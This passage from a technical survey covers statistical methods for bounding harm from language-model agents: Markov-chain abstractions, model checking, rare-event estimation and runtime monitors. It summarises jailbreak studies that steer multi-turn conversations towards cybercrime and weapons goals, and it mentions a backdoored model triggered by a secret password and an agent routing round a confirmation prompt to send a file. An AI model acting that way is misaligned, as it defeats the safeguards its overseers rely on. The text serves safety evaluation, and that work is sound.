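In *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) recorded models' activations at the end of each sentence of the reasoning they write before answering, and fitted a process that switches between a few hidden regimes. They then checked the Chapman–Kolmogorov equation, which says that the two-step probabilities of a first-order chain follow from its one-step probabilities. With the refusal figures above, the probability of a refusal two turns after a refusal should be 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.33 = 0.84.

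In models trained for reasoning, the regimes satisfied this equation more closely than shuffled sequences did. The Bayesian information criterion, which usually penalises extra parameters more than AIC does, also favoured first-order chains in most cases. These results only weakly support the Markov assumption, because the program that assigned sentences to regimes already assumed a first-order chain. The shuffled sequences are also a poor comparison, because steps with no memory satisfy the equation too, apart from sampling noise.

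### Drift during a run and differences between tasks

The hazard is the probability that a run fails at the next step, given that it has not failed yet. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) suggested that an agent's hazard is constant per minute of the time a human would need for the task. Doubling a task's length would then square the probability of success. Ord withdrew this hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after newer analysis suggested that the hazard falls during a task.

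One way to look for drift is to estimate the hazard separately at each step. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) does this for episodes of up to 20 steps, where the event of interest is an agent's first "claim", an action that ends its run:

log( h(t) / (1 − h(t)) ) = α_t + X·β

Here h(t) is the hazard at step t, X describes the experimental conditions, β gives their effects, and α_t can change from step to step. If α_t hardly changes, a constant hazard is plausible. But a change in α_t does not prove drift, because hidden differences between runs can also cause it.

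*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't distinguish between these explanations. If every task has a constant hazard but some tasks are harder than others, the hard ones fail early and the combined hazard falls. Even a hazard that rises within each task can produce the same curve.

Repeated runs of the same task provide more information. Zhao constructs three models with identical success curves but a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises during a task. At the task length where one run succeeds half the time, two runs of the same task both succeed with probability 0.33, 0.36 and 0.43, respectively. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* proposes a simpler check for hidden differences, comparing this probability with the square of the success rate. In the earlier retry example, where half of all first attempts succeed, two independent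 first attempts at the same task both succeed 41% of the time, compared with 25% if all tasks were equally hard.

Zhao also tested whether a model performs the same steps equally well in short and long tasks. Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, worked through 100 chains of small calculations in which each step used the previous result. Each chain had a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps, and the model attempted every version eight times. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version but in 573 of 800 runs of the long one.

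In a repeat with different sampling settings, the failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when the task ended there and 13.4% when it continued to step 48. For a second model, gpt-oss-20b, the gap between tasks of 48 and 96 steps was 31.5 percentage points. The largest single cause of the gap for both models was the longer list of numbers in the prompt. A chain learned from short tasks can therefore underestimate the failure rate on longer ones, even where the steps are identical, and collecting more short traces would not reveal the problem.

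### Chains recovered from activations

A Markov chain built from a network's activations can pass an order test even if its transitions describe the text the network read rather than anything it learned. Abdullah X (2026) investigated this problem in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, using small transformers trained on data from known hidden Markov models. Each hidden Markov model has four hidden states and emits one of six symbols at every step, and the transformer sees only the symbols. In the easy version, three of the four states each emit one particular symbol more than 70% of the time. In the hard version, no state emits any symbol more than 25% of the time, so the symbols reveal little about the state.

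X trained five transformers on each version until they predicted the next symbol almost as well as possible. X then clustered their activations into four groups, used the known states to match each group to a state, and counted moves between groups on new sequences. The table gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the recovered and true transition probabilities, where 0 is a perfect match. The untrained networks had the same design but random weights.

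| Version | Trained | Untrained | Shuffled groups | Effect of swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 | 0.227 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 | 0.072 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 | 0.002 |

In the easy version, both the trained and untrained networks gave a far better chain than the shuffled groups, because the symbols alone nearly reveal the states and this information survives in a network with random weights. Training clearly improved the chain only in the medium version. In the hard version, the recovered chain was no better than chance, even though the networks predicted the next symbol almost as well as the available information allowed. A network can therefore predict well without containing a chain that this method can find.

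The last column comes from an experiment in which X replaced an activation with one from another sequence. If the groups matter to the network's output, a replacement from a different group should change the prediction more than one from the same group. The column shows this difference, which was large in the easy version and almost zero in the hard one. The trained networks in the easy version used the group information, but the input still largely determined their transitions.

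An order test gave similar results. Knowing the previous group improved the prediction of the next one by 0.104 nats (a unit of information) in the easy version, 0.032 in the medium version and almost nothing in the hard one. In the easy version, also knowing the group before that added another 0.011, although the true states form a first-order chain. The groups match those states imperfectly, so they have the same problem as mislabeled refusals.

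These networks had only two layers, and the clustering program received the correct number of states, which nobody knows for a real language model. Even so, comparing a trained network's chain with an untrained network's is a useful control for methods such as LUNA and ReGA, which also cluster activations. If a chain mostly reflects the input, its probabilities will change when users write differently, even if the model stays the same.

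### Assuming the Markov property

Some researchers assume the Markov property and derive guarantees from it. Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025), in *The 4/δ Bound*, study a loop in which a language model writes code and a verifier checks it. The process has four stages: writing the code, compiling it, finding facts that hold on every pass through a loop, and completing the proof. Each attempt at a stage succeeds with the same probability δ, and after a failure the model tries again. A stage then takes 1/δ attempts on average, so all four take 4/δ, or eight if δ is 0.5.

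Dantas and colleagues justify the assumption partly by claiming that each step of a language model's written reasoning depends only on the step before it. But the model computes every token from the whole prefix, so any earlier sentence can influence the next one. They also argue that language models behave like Markov processes because the models generate text token by token within a limited context window. They do when the state contains all the text in the window, but the states in the paper record only the current stage.

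The verifier returns error messages so that the next attempt can improve on the last one. If this works, the probability of success should rise after a failure. But it may also fall as failed attempts fill the context window. Either change would violate the assumption that δ is constant.

The cited values for δ, from 0.36 to 0.88, come from published benchmark success rates. These rates are averages over tasks of different difficulty, and using them can badly underestimate the number of retries. In the retry example, the first-attempt success rate of 0.5 predicts an average of two attempts, but the true average is 5.56. If the model can never solve some tasks, the loop never ends for them, so the guarantee that it eventually finishes fails.

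Dantas and colleagues report that 90,000 trials confirmed the bound. In each trial, a program drew random numbers from the distributions that the theory assumes. At δ = 0.1, the trials averaged 39.88 attempts, close to the predicted 40. This confirms the arithmetic but does not test whether language models follow those distributions. They leave tests with real models for future work and acknowledge that δ may drift. They suggest monitoring the success rate and resetting the context when that rate falls.

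### Longer memory, richer states and separate chains

If a chain fails an order test, an engineer can give it a longer memory. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) explains that a chain depending on the last w steps is a first-order chain whose states are windows of w steps. A model checker can therefore still analyse it, but a chain with five states needs 25 for two steps of memory and 125 for three. To study a memory of ten steps, the same paper cut the number of symbols from eight to two, which reduced the number of possible windows from about a billion to 1,024.

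A longer window doesn't help if the relevant event, such as an instruction at the start of a run, happened much earlier, but the engineer can add that event to the state. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) found that models trained with an explicit current state did much better on logic tasks than models given only their past actions. But the state must come from the environment, hand-written rules or another learned model, which can make mistakes. A puzzle's rules determine what belongs in the state, but nobody can list everything in a customer's messages that might affect an agent. Zhao's results suggest that task length is worth adding to the state.

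When the missing information cannot be recorded, *Measuring the Unmeasurable* suggests a hidden Markov model. In the retry example, the hidden state would be the task's difficulty. But the engineer must then estimate more probabilities from the same traces and label states that nobody observes. The paper also suggests semi-Markov models, which allow any distribution for the time spent in a state. They can correct wrong durations, but they don't help if the next state depends on how the agent reached the current one.

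Another remedy is to use a separate chain for each kind of task, as *SafetyDrift* does, but someone must then identify the kind of task before choosing a chain. Splitting the traces also weakens the tests. In the coding example, AIC no longer rejected the first-order chain when there were only ten failed tests. An engineer who keeps changing the states until a chain passes may end up with one that passes by luck, so the final chain needs a test on traces not used in the search.

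## Statistical model checking without an abstraction

An engineer who wants the probability of a single event can estimate it without building or testing a Markov chain. Statistical model checking runs the real system many times, checks whether each run satisfies the temporal formula, and uses the share that do to bound the true probability. For P≤0.01 [ F harm ], the engineer counts the runs in which harm occurs and tests whether that count is compatible with a rate of at most 1%.

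Younes and Simmons introduced statistical model checking in 2002. They borrowed acceptance sampling from quality control, where an inspector tests a few items to decide whether to accept a whole batch. In 2004, Sen, Viswanathan and Agha adapted the method to black-box systems, which an analyst can observe but not control. *Statistical Model Checking* (2010), an early overview, cites both papers.

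Statistical model checking requires little access to the system. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues, 2026) uses MultiVeStA, a tool that needs only three operations from a simulator: restart with a new random seed, advance one step, and return the value of the quantity being measured. The engineer doesn't need the model's weights, its next-token probabilities or a list of states. The system also doesn't have to satisfy the Markov condition, because every run comes from the real system with all its memory.

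### How many runs

Let X be 1 if a run is harmful and 0 if it isn't, let P be the true probability of harm and let P̂ be the share of harmful runs among n independent runs. Markov's inequality, which has nothing to do with Markov chains, limits how often a positive quantity can be much larger than its average. Applied to an exponential of the total, it gives for any λ > 0

Pr(P̂ − P ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−λnε) · ( E[e^(λ(X − P))] )^n

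The average E[…] appears to the power n because the runs are independent. Hoeffding proved in 1963 that this average is at most e^(λ²/8) for any X between 0 and 1. The right-hand side is then at most e^(n(λ²/8 − λε)), which is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2nε²). The same limit applies to estimates that are too low, so

Pr(|P̂ − P| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²), which yields the 185 runs needed for ε = 0.1. An error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence requires ln(40) / 0.0002, or 18,445 runs when rounded up. Halving the error takes four times as many runs, but the number of runs doesn't depend on the size of the language model.

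Hoeffding's bound must cover the worst case, a probability near one half, so it requires more runs than necessary when harm is rare. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the exact binomial distribution instead. The upper limit of a 95% interval is the harm rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing the observed number of harmful runs or fewer, and the lower limit is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing that number or more. If 10 of 1,000 runs are harmful, the interval is 0.5% to 1.8%, while Hoeffding's bound allows an error of 4.3 percentage points either way.

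If none of n runs is harmful, the 95% upper confidence limit on the harm rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A system with harm rate p produces n harmless runs in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about −ln(0.05)/n, or 3/n. Supporting a limit of 1% therefore takes about 300 harmless runs, and supporting a limit of one in a million takes about three million. The same arithmetic determines how far a driverless car must drive to show that its crash rate is low.

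A system that barely meets its limit will usually fail this test. If the true rate is 0.5%, the chance of 299 harmless runs in a row is 22%.

Nazeri and colleagues computed Clopper–Pearson intervals for one prompt at two temperatures. At 0.7 they saw no harmful replies, so the lower limit stayed at zero. At 1.0 they saw four, and the interval jumped when those replies appeared. The stated confidence holds only if the number of runs is chosen in advance. An engineer who watches the interval and stops when it looks good will be wrong more often than the stated 5% or 1%.

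### Stopping early

The sequential probability ratio test, which Wald developed in the 1940s, lets the engineer check the evidence after every run. The engineer chooses a rate p₀ that is clearly acceptable and a higher rate p₁ that is clearly not. After n runs with k harmful ones, the test computes how much better p₁ explains the results than p₀:

Λ = k · ln(p₁/p₀) + (n − k) · ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

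The test rejects the system when Λ reaches ln((1 − β)/α) and accepts it when Λ falls to ln(β/(1 − α)), where α is roughly the chance of rejecting a system with rate p₀ and β is roughly the chance of accepting one with rate p₁.

With p₀ = 0.5%, p₁ = 1.5% and error rates of 5%, the test stops when Λ reaches 2.94 or −2.94. Each harmful run adds 1.10 to Λ and each harmless run subtracts 0.0101, so the test accepts if the first 292 runs are all harmless and rejects if three of the first 37 are harmful. On average it takes about 580 runs when the true rate is 0.5% and about 410 when it is 1.5%. A test with a fixed number of runs would need around 1,000.

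The error rates don't apply to systems whose true rate is between p₀ and p₁. The customer-records agent, whose true rate is 1.25%, would pass this test about one time in seven. Moving p₀ to 1% and p₁ to 1.25% would make the error rates apply to this agent, but the test would then take about 9,000 runs on average. Rates close to the limit take many runs to classify with any method.

### Independent runs that end

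All these formulas assume independent runs from one fixed distribution. If an agent keeps notes between tasks, the runs are not independent, because an early mistake can affect every later run. If the provider updates the model during the test, the distribution changes. Repeating tasks causes a less obvious problem. Twenty attempts at each of 50 tasks give 1,000 runs and a precise estimate for those tasks, but only 50 independent draws from the tasks users might set.

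Each run also needs a label, which brings the difficulties of LLM judges, and the run must end. In practice, some runs don't. When Blando and colleagues gave small language models a simple task that required several tool calls, a model with 2 billion parameters got stuck every time. If 2% of runs hit a time limit, a cautious engineer counts them as harmful for the upper bound and harmless for the lower bound, as with the probability in a pruned tree's sinks.

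Finite runs alone can't establish that harm never occurs over unlimited time. A run can refute "always no harm" by reaching harm, but a run without harm after 1,000 steps might reach it at step 1,001. If 300 runs of 1,000 steps are all harmless, the probability of harm within 1,000 steps is at most about 1% by the rule of three. A constant risk of 0.00001 per step fits this result but would make harm almost certain over a million steps. To say anything about later steps, the engineer needs an assumption about how the system continues, such as a Markov chain or a risk that stops growing. This problem doesn't arise for chatbot replies and agents with a step limit, because "always" then means "until the end of the run".

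Formulas with one probability inside another also require a lot of computation. To check that an agent never enters a situation where the probability of a leak is above 1%, an engineer would have to sample hundreds of continuations from every situation in every run.

Even simple formulas can take too long to check when each run involves many calls to a language model. Blando and colleagues measured the running time in a simulation of housing segregation, in which agents on a 20-by-20 grid move if too few of their neighbours resemble them. One agent used a language model to classify its neighbours, and the others followed a fixed rule. MultiVeStA estimated the share of contented agents at each of 60 steps, to within 0.05 at 95% confidence. It needed only 20 runs, which took 8,917 seconds with the language model and about 2 seconds without it. Each run made 61 calls to the model, at about 7.3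 seconds per call.

Twenty runs were enough because the share is an average over roughly 320 agents and hardly varies between runs. A yes-or-no event such as a leak varies far more, and estimating its probability to the same precision would take 738 runs by Hoeffding's formula, or nearly four days at this speed. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take 95 days. The two versions of the simulation gave statistically indistinguishable results, but this is weak evidence that language models can replace fixed rules without changing the results, since only one agent in about 320 used a language model.

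### Importance sampling and splitting

Rare harm makes plain sampling impractical even when runs are cheap. Importance sampling draws runs from a different distribution, the proposal, in which harm is common, and then corrects for the change. If p(x) is the probability of run x in the real system and q(x) its probability under the proposal, then

P(harm) = average over runs from q of [ p(x)/q(x) if x is harmful, otherwise 0 ]

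Suppose a chatbot begins its reply to a request with "Sure" once in 1,000 times, and a tenth of those replies are harmful, so the harm probability is 0.0001. An engineer changes the model so that it begins with "Sure" half the time. About 50 of 1,000 replies are then harmful, and each has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimate is 50 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's harm probability. Plain sampling would need about 500,000 replies to produce 50 harmful ones.

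The estimate can be far too low if the proposal rarely produces some kinds of harmful reply. Suppose the chatbot also gives harmful replies that begin with an apology, with a total probability of 0.0003, and that the proposal produces these only once in 100,000 replies. A sample of 1,000 will almost certainly contain none, so the estimate will be about 0.0001 when the true value is 0.0004. If one does appear, its weight of 30 raises the estimate to about 0.03. Nearly every estimate is therefore too low, even though the average over many repetitions is correct.

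Splitting divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. For a leak, the levels might be opening a confidential file, attaching it to an email, entering an outside address and pressing send. If each level has a one-in-ten chance of being reached once the previous one has been, the leak has a probability of 0.0001. The engineer runs the agent 1,000 times, generates 1,000 continuations from the 100 or so runs that opened a file, and repeats this at each level. Multiplying the four success rates gives the estimate from about 4,000 partial runs. Continuing a chatbot's run requires only the prefix, but continuing an agent's run also requires a saved copy of the files, accounts and web pages that the agent can change. Splitting can miss leaks that bypass the chosen levels, such as a file shared through a public link.

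### Rare outputs of small language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) benchmarks such methods on three small transformers with one, two and four layers. It draws random prompts from eight distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or shuffled English words. The event is that the model outputs a particular target token next. The model always outputs its most likely next token, so all the randomness comes from the prompts.

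"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" estimates the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion prompts per distribution, then selects 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, too few for plain sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

Two of the methods used importance sampling. One raised the probability of prompt tokens that tend to increase the target's score, treating each position separately. The other changed one token at a time in a random walk that favoured prompts with a high target score. A third method split the model's final activation vector into two parts, recombined the parts from different prompts as if they were independent, and counted how many combinations would produce the target. It turned 65,536 samples into over four billion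 artificial ones this way, without searching for a prompt that triggers the target.

Both kinds of importance sampling beat the recombination method, which beat a simple extrapolation from a normal distribution. The random walk did better on larger models, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in those models.

Wu and Hilton still think methods that do not search for inputs could be useful. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, but the output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. Importance sampling would have similar trouble with a model designed to misbehave only when given a secret password.

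In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) challenge the ranking. Importance sampling often found no triggering prompt for the rarest tokens and gave an estimate of zero. Because their error measure is undefined at zero, Wu and Hilton first adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Someone testing a deployed model doesn't know these probabilities, so they couldn't make the adjustment.

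Parulekar and Liu apply splitting directly to the activations. Their score is the target token's margin over the most likely other token, which is negative until the target becomes the most likely token.

1. Start with a population of activation vectors and discard those with the lowest scores.
2. Copy the survivors, then move the copies by small random steps that keep them above the current threshold and plausible under a distribution fitted to real activations.
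3. Raise the threshold and repeat until the target token wins.
4. Multiply the shares that survived each round.

On the same benchmark, splitting had less bias than recombination, which overestimated the rarest probabilities most, but splitting's errors varied more between tokens. The better method depends on how heavily each kind of error is penalized. Recombination does better on Wu and Hilton's measure, which gives a loss of 6.7 to an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 to one ten times too high. Under a measure that penalizes both errors about equally, splitting does better on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer one. A safety team may prefer overestimates, but neither method guarantees an upper bound. Splitting depends on the fitted distribution, and Parulekar and Liu trace some of its worst underestimates to a poor fit in the tails.

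### Rare harmful replies

Single tokens are easy to filter, so the benchmark is far from the harms that developers worry about. Several methods from 2026 estimate the probability of harm in complete replies. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling for fixed prompts. It samples replies from the same model with a vector added to its activations to make harmful replies more likely. If the vector is too strong, the modified model produces replies that the original would hardly ever give. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) instead cuts a reply at a random point, regenerates the rest and favours changes that bring the reply closer to the rare event.

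Such methods add overhead. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), one estimate took 214 seconds, including training the proposal model, while a plain sample took 0.0046 seconds. Plain sampling could have produced about 46,000 replies in the same time, enough to see an event with a probability of 0.1% about 46 times. The more complex method is therefore worth using only for much rarer events.

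A developer may also want to know how risk grows with the number of users. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a prompt's elicitation probability as the probability that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They find that the largest elicitation probability in a set of prompts grows predictably with the size of the set. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that one prompt in n exceeds, then −log Q(n) follows a power law in n. They fit this law to the ten riskiest prompts in a test and extrapolate to larger sets of prompts.

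Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of about 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the riskiest prompt in 10,000 will have a probability of about 0.002, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 0.017.

The main experiment used requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 generated prompts per substance and four models from Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 families. When tests of 900 prompts were used to forecast results for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close, but the average error was a factor of 50, so some forecasts were very far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72%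 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the prompts.

Most of these forecasts concern the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little computation. A smaller experiment counted any reply containing a key ingredient, and its average error was only a factor of 1.5. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the prompts in deployment differ from those in the test, as they would if attackers adapted to the model's refusals. The forecast also assumes that the power law continues beyond the data, so it lacks the guarantee of a Clopper–Pearson interval.

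*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) gives lower bounds on how many replies a model will give to a prompt before the first unsafe one. The bounds have a coverage guarantee that assumes no particular form for the distribution, so they do not rely on the power law. However, a guarantee of this kind still requires new prompts to resemble those used for calibration.

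### Certified bounds for conversations

Harm often emerges over several turns of a conversation, as a user approaches a forbidden topic step by step. In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) applied statistical model checking to such conversations. They took 68 harmful goals from HarmBench, 28 about chemical or biological weapons and 40 about cybercrime, and generated 100 related but less harmful questions for each. They then linked questions with similar meanings and used four methods to sample five-question conversations.

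- Random: the questions are unrelated draws, and each has a 20% chance of a jailbreak text in front of it.
- Path: each question is linked to the next.
- Targeted path: the last question must also resemble the harmful goal.
- Adaptive: the next question tends to move towards the goal after an answer and away from it after a refusal.

The testers generated the questions with a Markov chain that simulates the user, and they chose its probabilities themselves. The replies come from the language model itself, so the bounds don't depend on an abstraction of it. For each goal and sampling method, the testers ran 50 conversations, counted those in which GPT-4o judged that at least one reply revealed the harmful information, and computed a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval. The table gives the median lower and upper limits over the cybercrime goals.

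| Model | Random | Path | Targeted path | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0–7% | 0–11% | 0–11% | 0–7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3–21% | 12–37% | 20–47% | 20–47% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9–31% | 23–51% | 31–60% | 32–61% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37–66% | 26–55% | 43–72% | 39–68% |
| Mistral Large | 65–89% | 40–69% | 53–80% | 57–83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72–94% | 47–75% | 54–81% | 54–81% |

The highest lower limit, 72% for DeepSeek-R1, corresponds to 42 or 43 harmful conversations out of 50. Sampling error can't explain a result that large. Low risks are much harder to certify with 50 runs. Nova Premier's upper limit of 7% corresponds to no harmful conversations, so it is the lowest limit that 50 runs can give.

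Each interval applies only to the sampling method used to produce it. Jailbreak texts worked best against DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral Large, while related questions worked better against Claude Sonnet 4. An attacker who searches for the most effective sequence could succeed more often than any of these averages. The judge's errors also affect the intervals. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged 2% of harmless replies, it would flag almost 10% of harmless five-reply conversations. That could account for a lower limit of 3%, but not one of 72%.

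Wang and colleagues argue that fixed test sets underestimate the risk. For DeepSeek-R1, the lower limit exceeded the harm rate for single questions by more than five percentage points in 157 of 160 combinations of cybercrime goal and sampling method, but exceeded the rate for a fixed set of five-question conversations by that much in only 22. Most of the difference therefore comes from testing whole conversations, which an ordinary benchmark can also do. The sampling adds a known margin of error and a precise description of the conversations it covers. *Lumos* (2025) specifies similar three-turn tests, including an adaptive one, and tests for gender bias with pairs of prompts that differ only in the subject's gender.

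### Sampling compared with learned chains

*Should We Learn Probabilistic Models for Model Checking?* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2016) compared direct sampling with learned chains on standard test systems, mostly communication protocols and hardware designs with known probabilities. Each method had the same time, from 30 seconds to 30 minutes. Two programs learned chains by merging points in the recorded runs, and PRISM then computed the probability of the property. Sampling was clearly more accurate. The learned chains came close for small systems, such as random chains with eight states, but were often far off for larger ones.

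This is consistent with the result of Bazille and colleagues that a chain built from plain counts gives exactly the same failure probability as the sample, because the learning programs in this comparison also merge histories that appear to have similar futures. Each wrong merge introduces an error. In a protocol for electing a leader, the true probability of success within a given number of rounds jumps as the number increases. Sampling reproduced these jumps, but the learned chain smoothed them out and was badly wrong at three, four and five rounds.

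An equal-time comparison also disadvantages learning when simulated runs take almost no time. For an agent that takes several minutes per run, the time spent fitting a small chain would hardly matter. The chain would still have no advantage in estimating the probability, from the start of a run, that a single event occurs, since at best it reproduces the sample's estimate.

Neither method handled rare events. In a protocol that resends lost messages, the property being checked was so improbable that no recorded run satisfied it, and both methods returned a probability of zero.

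A chain is more useful when nobody can restart the system. Wang and colleagues learned chains from one long recording of a water treatment plant and used them to predict readings from three of its sensors. On data from another day, the chains gave the next reading an average probability of 0.97 to 0.99. The readings change slowly, however, so a forecast of no change would also do well. But the researchers could not sample independent runs of the plant, and a chain can also answer questions about behavior over unlimited time.

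Engineers often value a chain because they can check new formulas on it without running the system again. Recorded runs offer much of the same benefit, since a program can evaluate any new formula on them if they contain the necessary labels. To estimate 100 formulas at once with an error of at most 0.01, an engineer replaces δ with δ/100 in Hoeffding's formula, which raises the number of runs from 18,445 to 41,471. This guarantee holds only if the engineer chooses the formulas before seeing the runs.

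Recorded runs can't provide the probability of a path that none of them took. A chain can estimate it by combining the beginning of one run with the end of another. If opening a confidential file, attaching it and sending it each occur in 1% of the relevant situations, a few thousand visits to each state are enough to estimate a leak probability of one in a million. Splitting also multiplies probabilities, but it continues each run from its real history, while the chain assumes that the history doesn't matter. In the retry example, this assumption made fifty failures look 50 times rarer than they were.

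A chain can also help explain a result. If sampling shows that 2% of runs end in a leak, the chain can show which step contributes most to that rate. It can also be used to estimate how far the rate would fall if a confirmation prompt halved the risk at that step. This estimate assumes that the agent behaves the same everywhere else. An agent that meets a confirmation prompt may look for another way to send the file, so the engineer has to add the prompt and sample new runs to find out whether it works.

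## Runtime verification in vehicles and robots, and what carries over

Sampling and model checking both describe many runs at once, usually before anyone relies on the system. Engineers who build cars, aircraft and robots also check each run as it happens. Their runtime monitors compare sensor readings or events with a formula or model, much as ProbGuard looks up an agent's current risk in a learned chain. No test or proof covers everything a car will meet on the road, and developers of language-model agents have the same problem.

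### Verdicts on an unfinished run

A monitor has only the part of the run that has already happened, so its verdict can be "satisfied", "violated" or "undecided". For "always no harm", the verdict stays undecided unless harm occurs. The possible verdicts depend on the formula:

| Formula | Can a monitor report "violated" mid-run? | Can it report "satisfied" mid-run? |
|---|---|---|
| Always no harm | yes | no |
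| Eventually done | no | yes |
| No confidential records open until done | yes | yes |
| Every request gets an answer at some later point | no | no |

The last formula never gets a verdict while the run continues, because an open request may still get an answer and a new request may arrive after the most recent answer.

A single run also can't show whether P≤0.01 [ F harm ] holds, because a system that leaks in 0.1% of runs could leak in that one, and a system that leaks in 50% of runs could complete it without a leak. A monitor can determine whether a run reached harm, but estimating the probability takes verdicts from many runs.

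*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) describes AgenticRV, a program that connects monitors to language-model agents, and warns against reading "no violation so far" as "satisfied". It also proves when a monitor's input is sufficient for exact verdicts: any two runs that look identical in that input must call for the same verdict. For example, suppose an agent may restart a server only if a manager approved the restart within the last six events. If an engineer filters out diagnostic messages to save computing time, six events in the filtered stream may span twenty real ones, so the monitor could accept an expired approval.

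All these monitors check the property itself. For a physical machine that is often too late, since a monitor for "the tank never overflows" raises an alarm only after the tank has overflowed.

### ModelPlex

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, monitor the assumptions behind a safety proof instead. They start with a mathematical model of a machine and its surroundings, and a proof that the model never reaches an unsafe state. The proof contains no probabilities and covers everything the model allows, but it applies only to the model. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, gives the example of renaming a file from "bouncing-ball" to "car" and proving it again, which would not make a car any safer.

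Their running example is a water tank. Let x be the amount of water, m the maximum and f the flow into the tank, which is negative when the tank drains. A controller chooses a new flow at least every ε seconds and must respect

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x) / ε

After t seconds the tank contains x + f·t. Since t is at most ε, the inflow adds at most m − x, so the total is at most m and the tank never overflows. With 90 litres in a 100-litre tank and ε = 4, any inflow up to 2.5 litres per second is safe until the next decision.

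ModelPlex uses a theorem prover to turn the model into a condition on two consecutive measurements, x and x⁺:

- −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x) / ε, so the controller made a permitted choice;
- x⁺ = x + f·t, so the water behaved as the model predicts;
- 0 ≤ t ≤ ε, x ≥ 0 and x⁺ ≥ 0, so the controller ran on time and the readings make physical sense.

Suppose the controller sets the inflow to 1 litre per second when the tank holds 90 litres. Four seconds later the sensor should read 94, but it reads 96. The tank has not overflowed, so a monitor for the safety property would not raise an alarm. But the real inflow is 1.5 litres per second, so the proof no longer applies to this tank.

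*ModelPlex* is useful because a satisfied monitor implies that the state the sensors just measured is safe. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which applies the method to safety rules for self-driving cars, explains why. The proof shows that every state the model can reach from a permitted start is safe, and the monitor shows that the model can reach the measured state.

A violated monitor shows only that the proof doesn't cover the system's behavior, not that the system is in danger. Platzer's proof for the bouncing ball assumes that the ball loses no speed when it hits the ground, and concludes that it never rises above its starting height. A real ball loses speed, so it violates the monitor, but it still never rises above its starting height.

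An alarm's timing matters as much as its meaning. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, distinguish bad commands from unexpected physics. If the controller commands a forbidden flow, the monitor can replace the command before it reaches the valve, and they prove that the system then stays safe. If the valve leaks, the monitor detects the deviation only after it has had an effect. A car can't undo such an effect, whereas a program can raise an exception and try something else.

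ModelPlex therefore includes a third check, which looks ahead to the next decision. It assumes a limit on how far the real system can depart from the model. If the true inflow could exceed the chosen one by up to 0.5 litres per second, the controller in the example can choose at most 2 litres per second instead of 2.5. Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that no guarantee is possible without such a limit, because a pump that could deliver any flow might fill the tank between two measurements.

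### Simplex and SOTER

When a monitor raises an alarm, something has to take over, and the usual design for this is the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008) traces the idea to Lui Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" and describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) divides the design into three parts. An advanced controller, which may be an unverified neural network, normally controls the machine. A safe controller is slower or less efficient, but engineers have proved that it keeps the machine out of danger. A decision module checks at regular intervals whether the machine could leave the safe region before the next check, and if so, it hands control to the safe controller.

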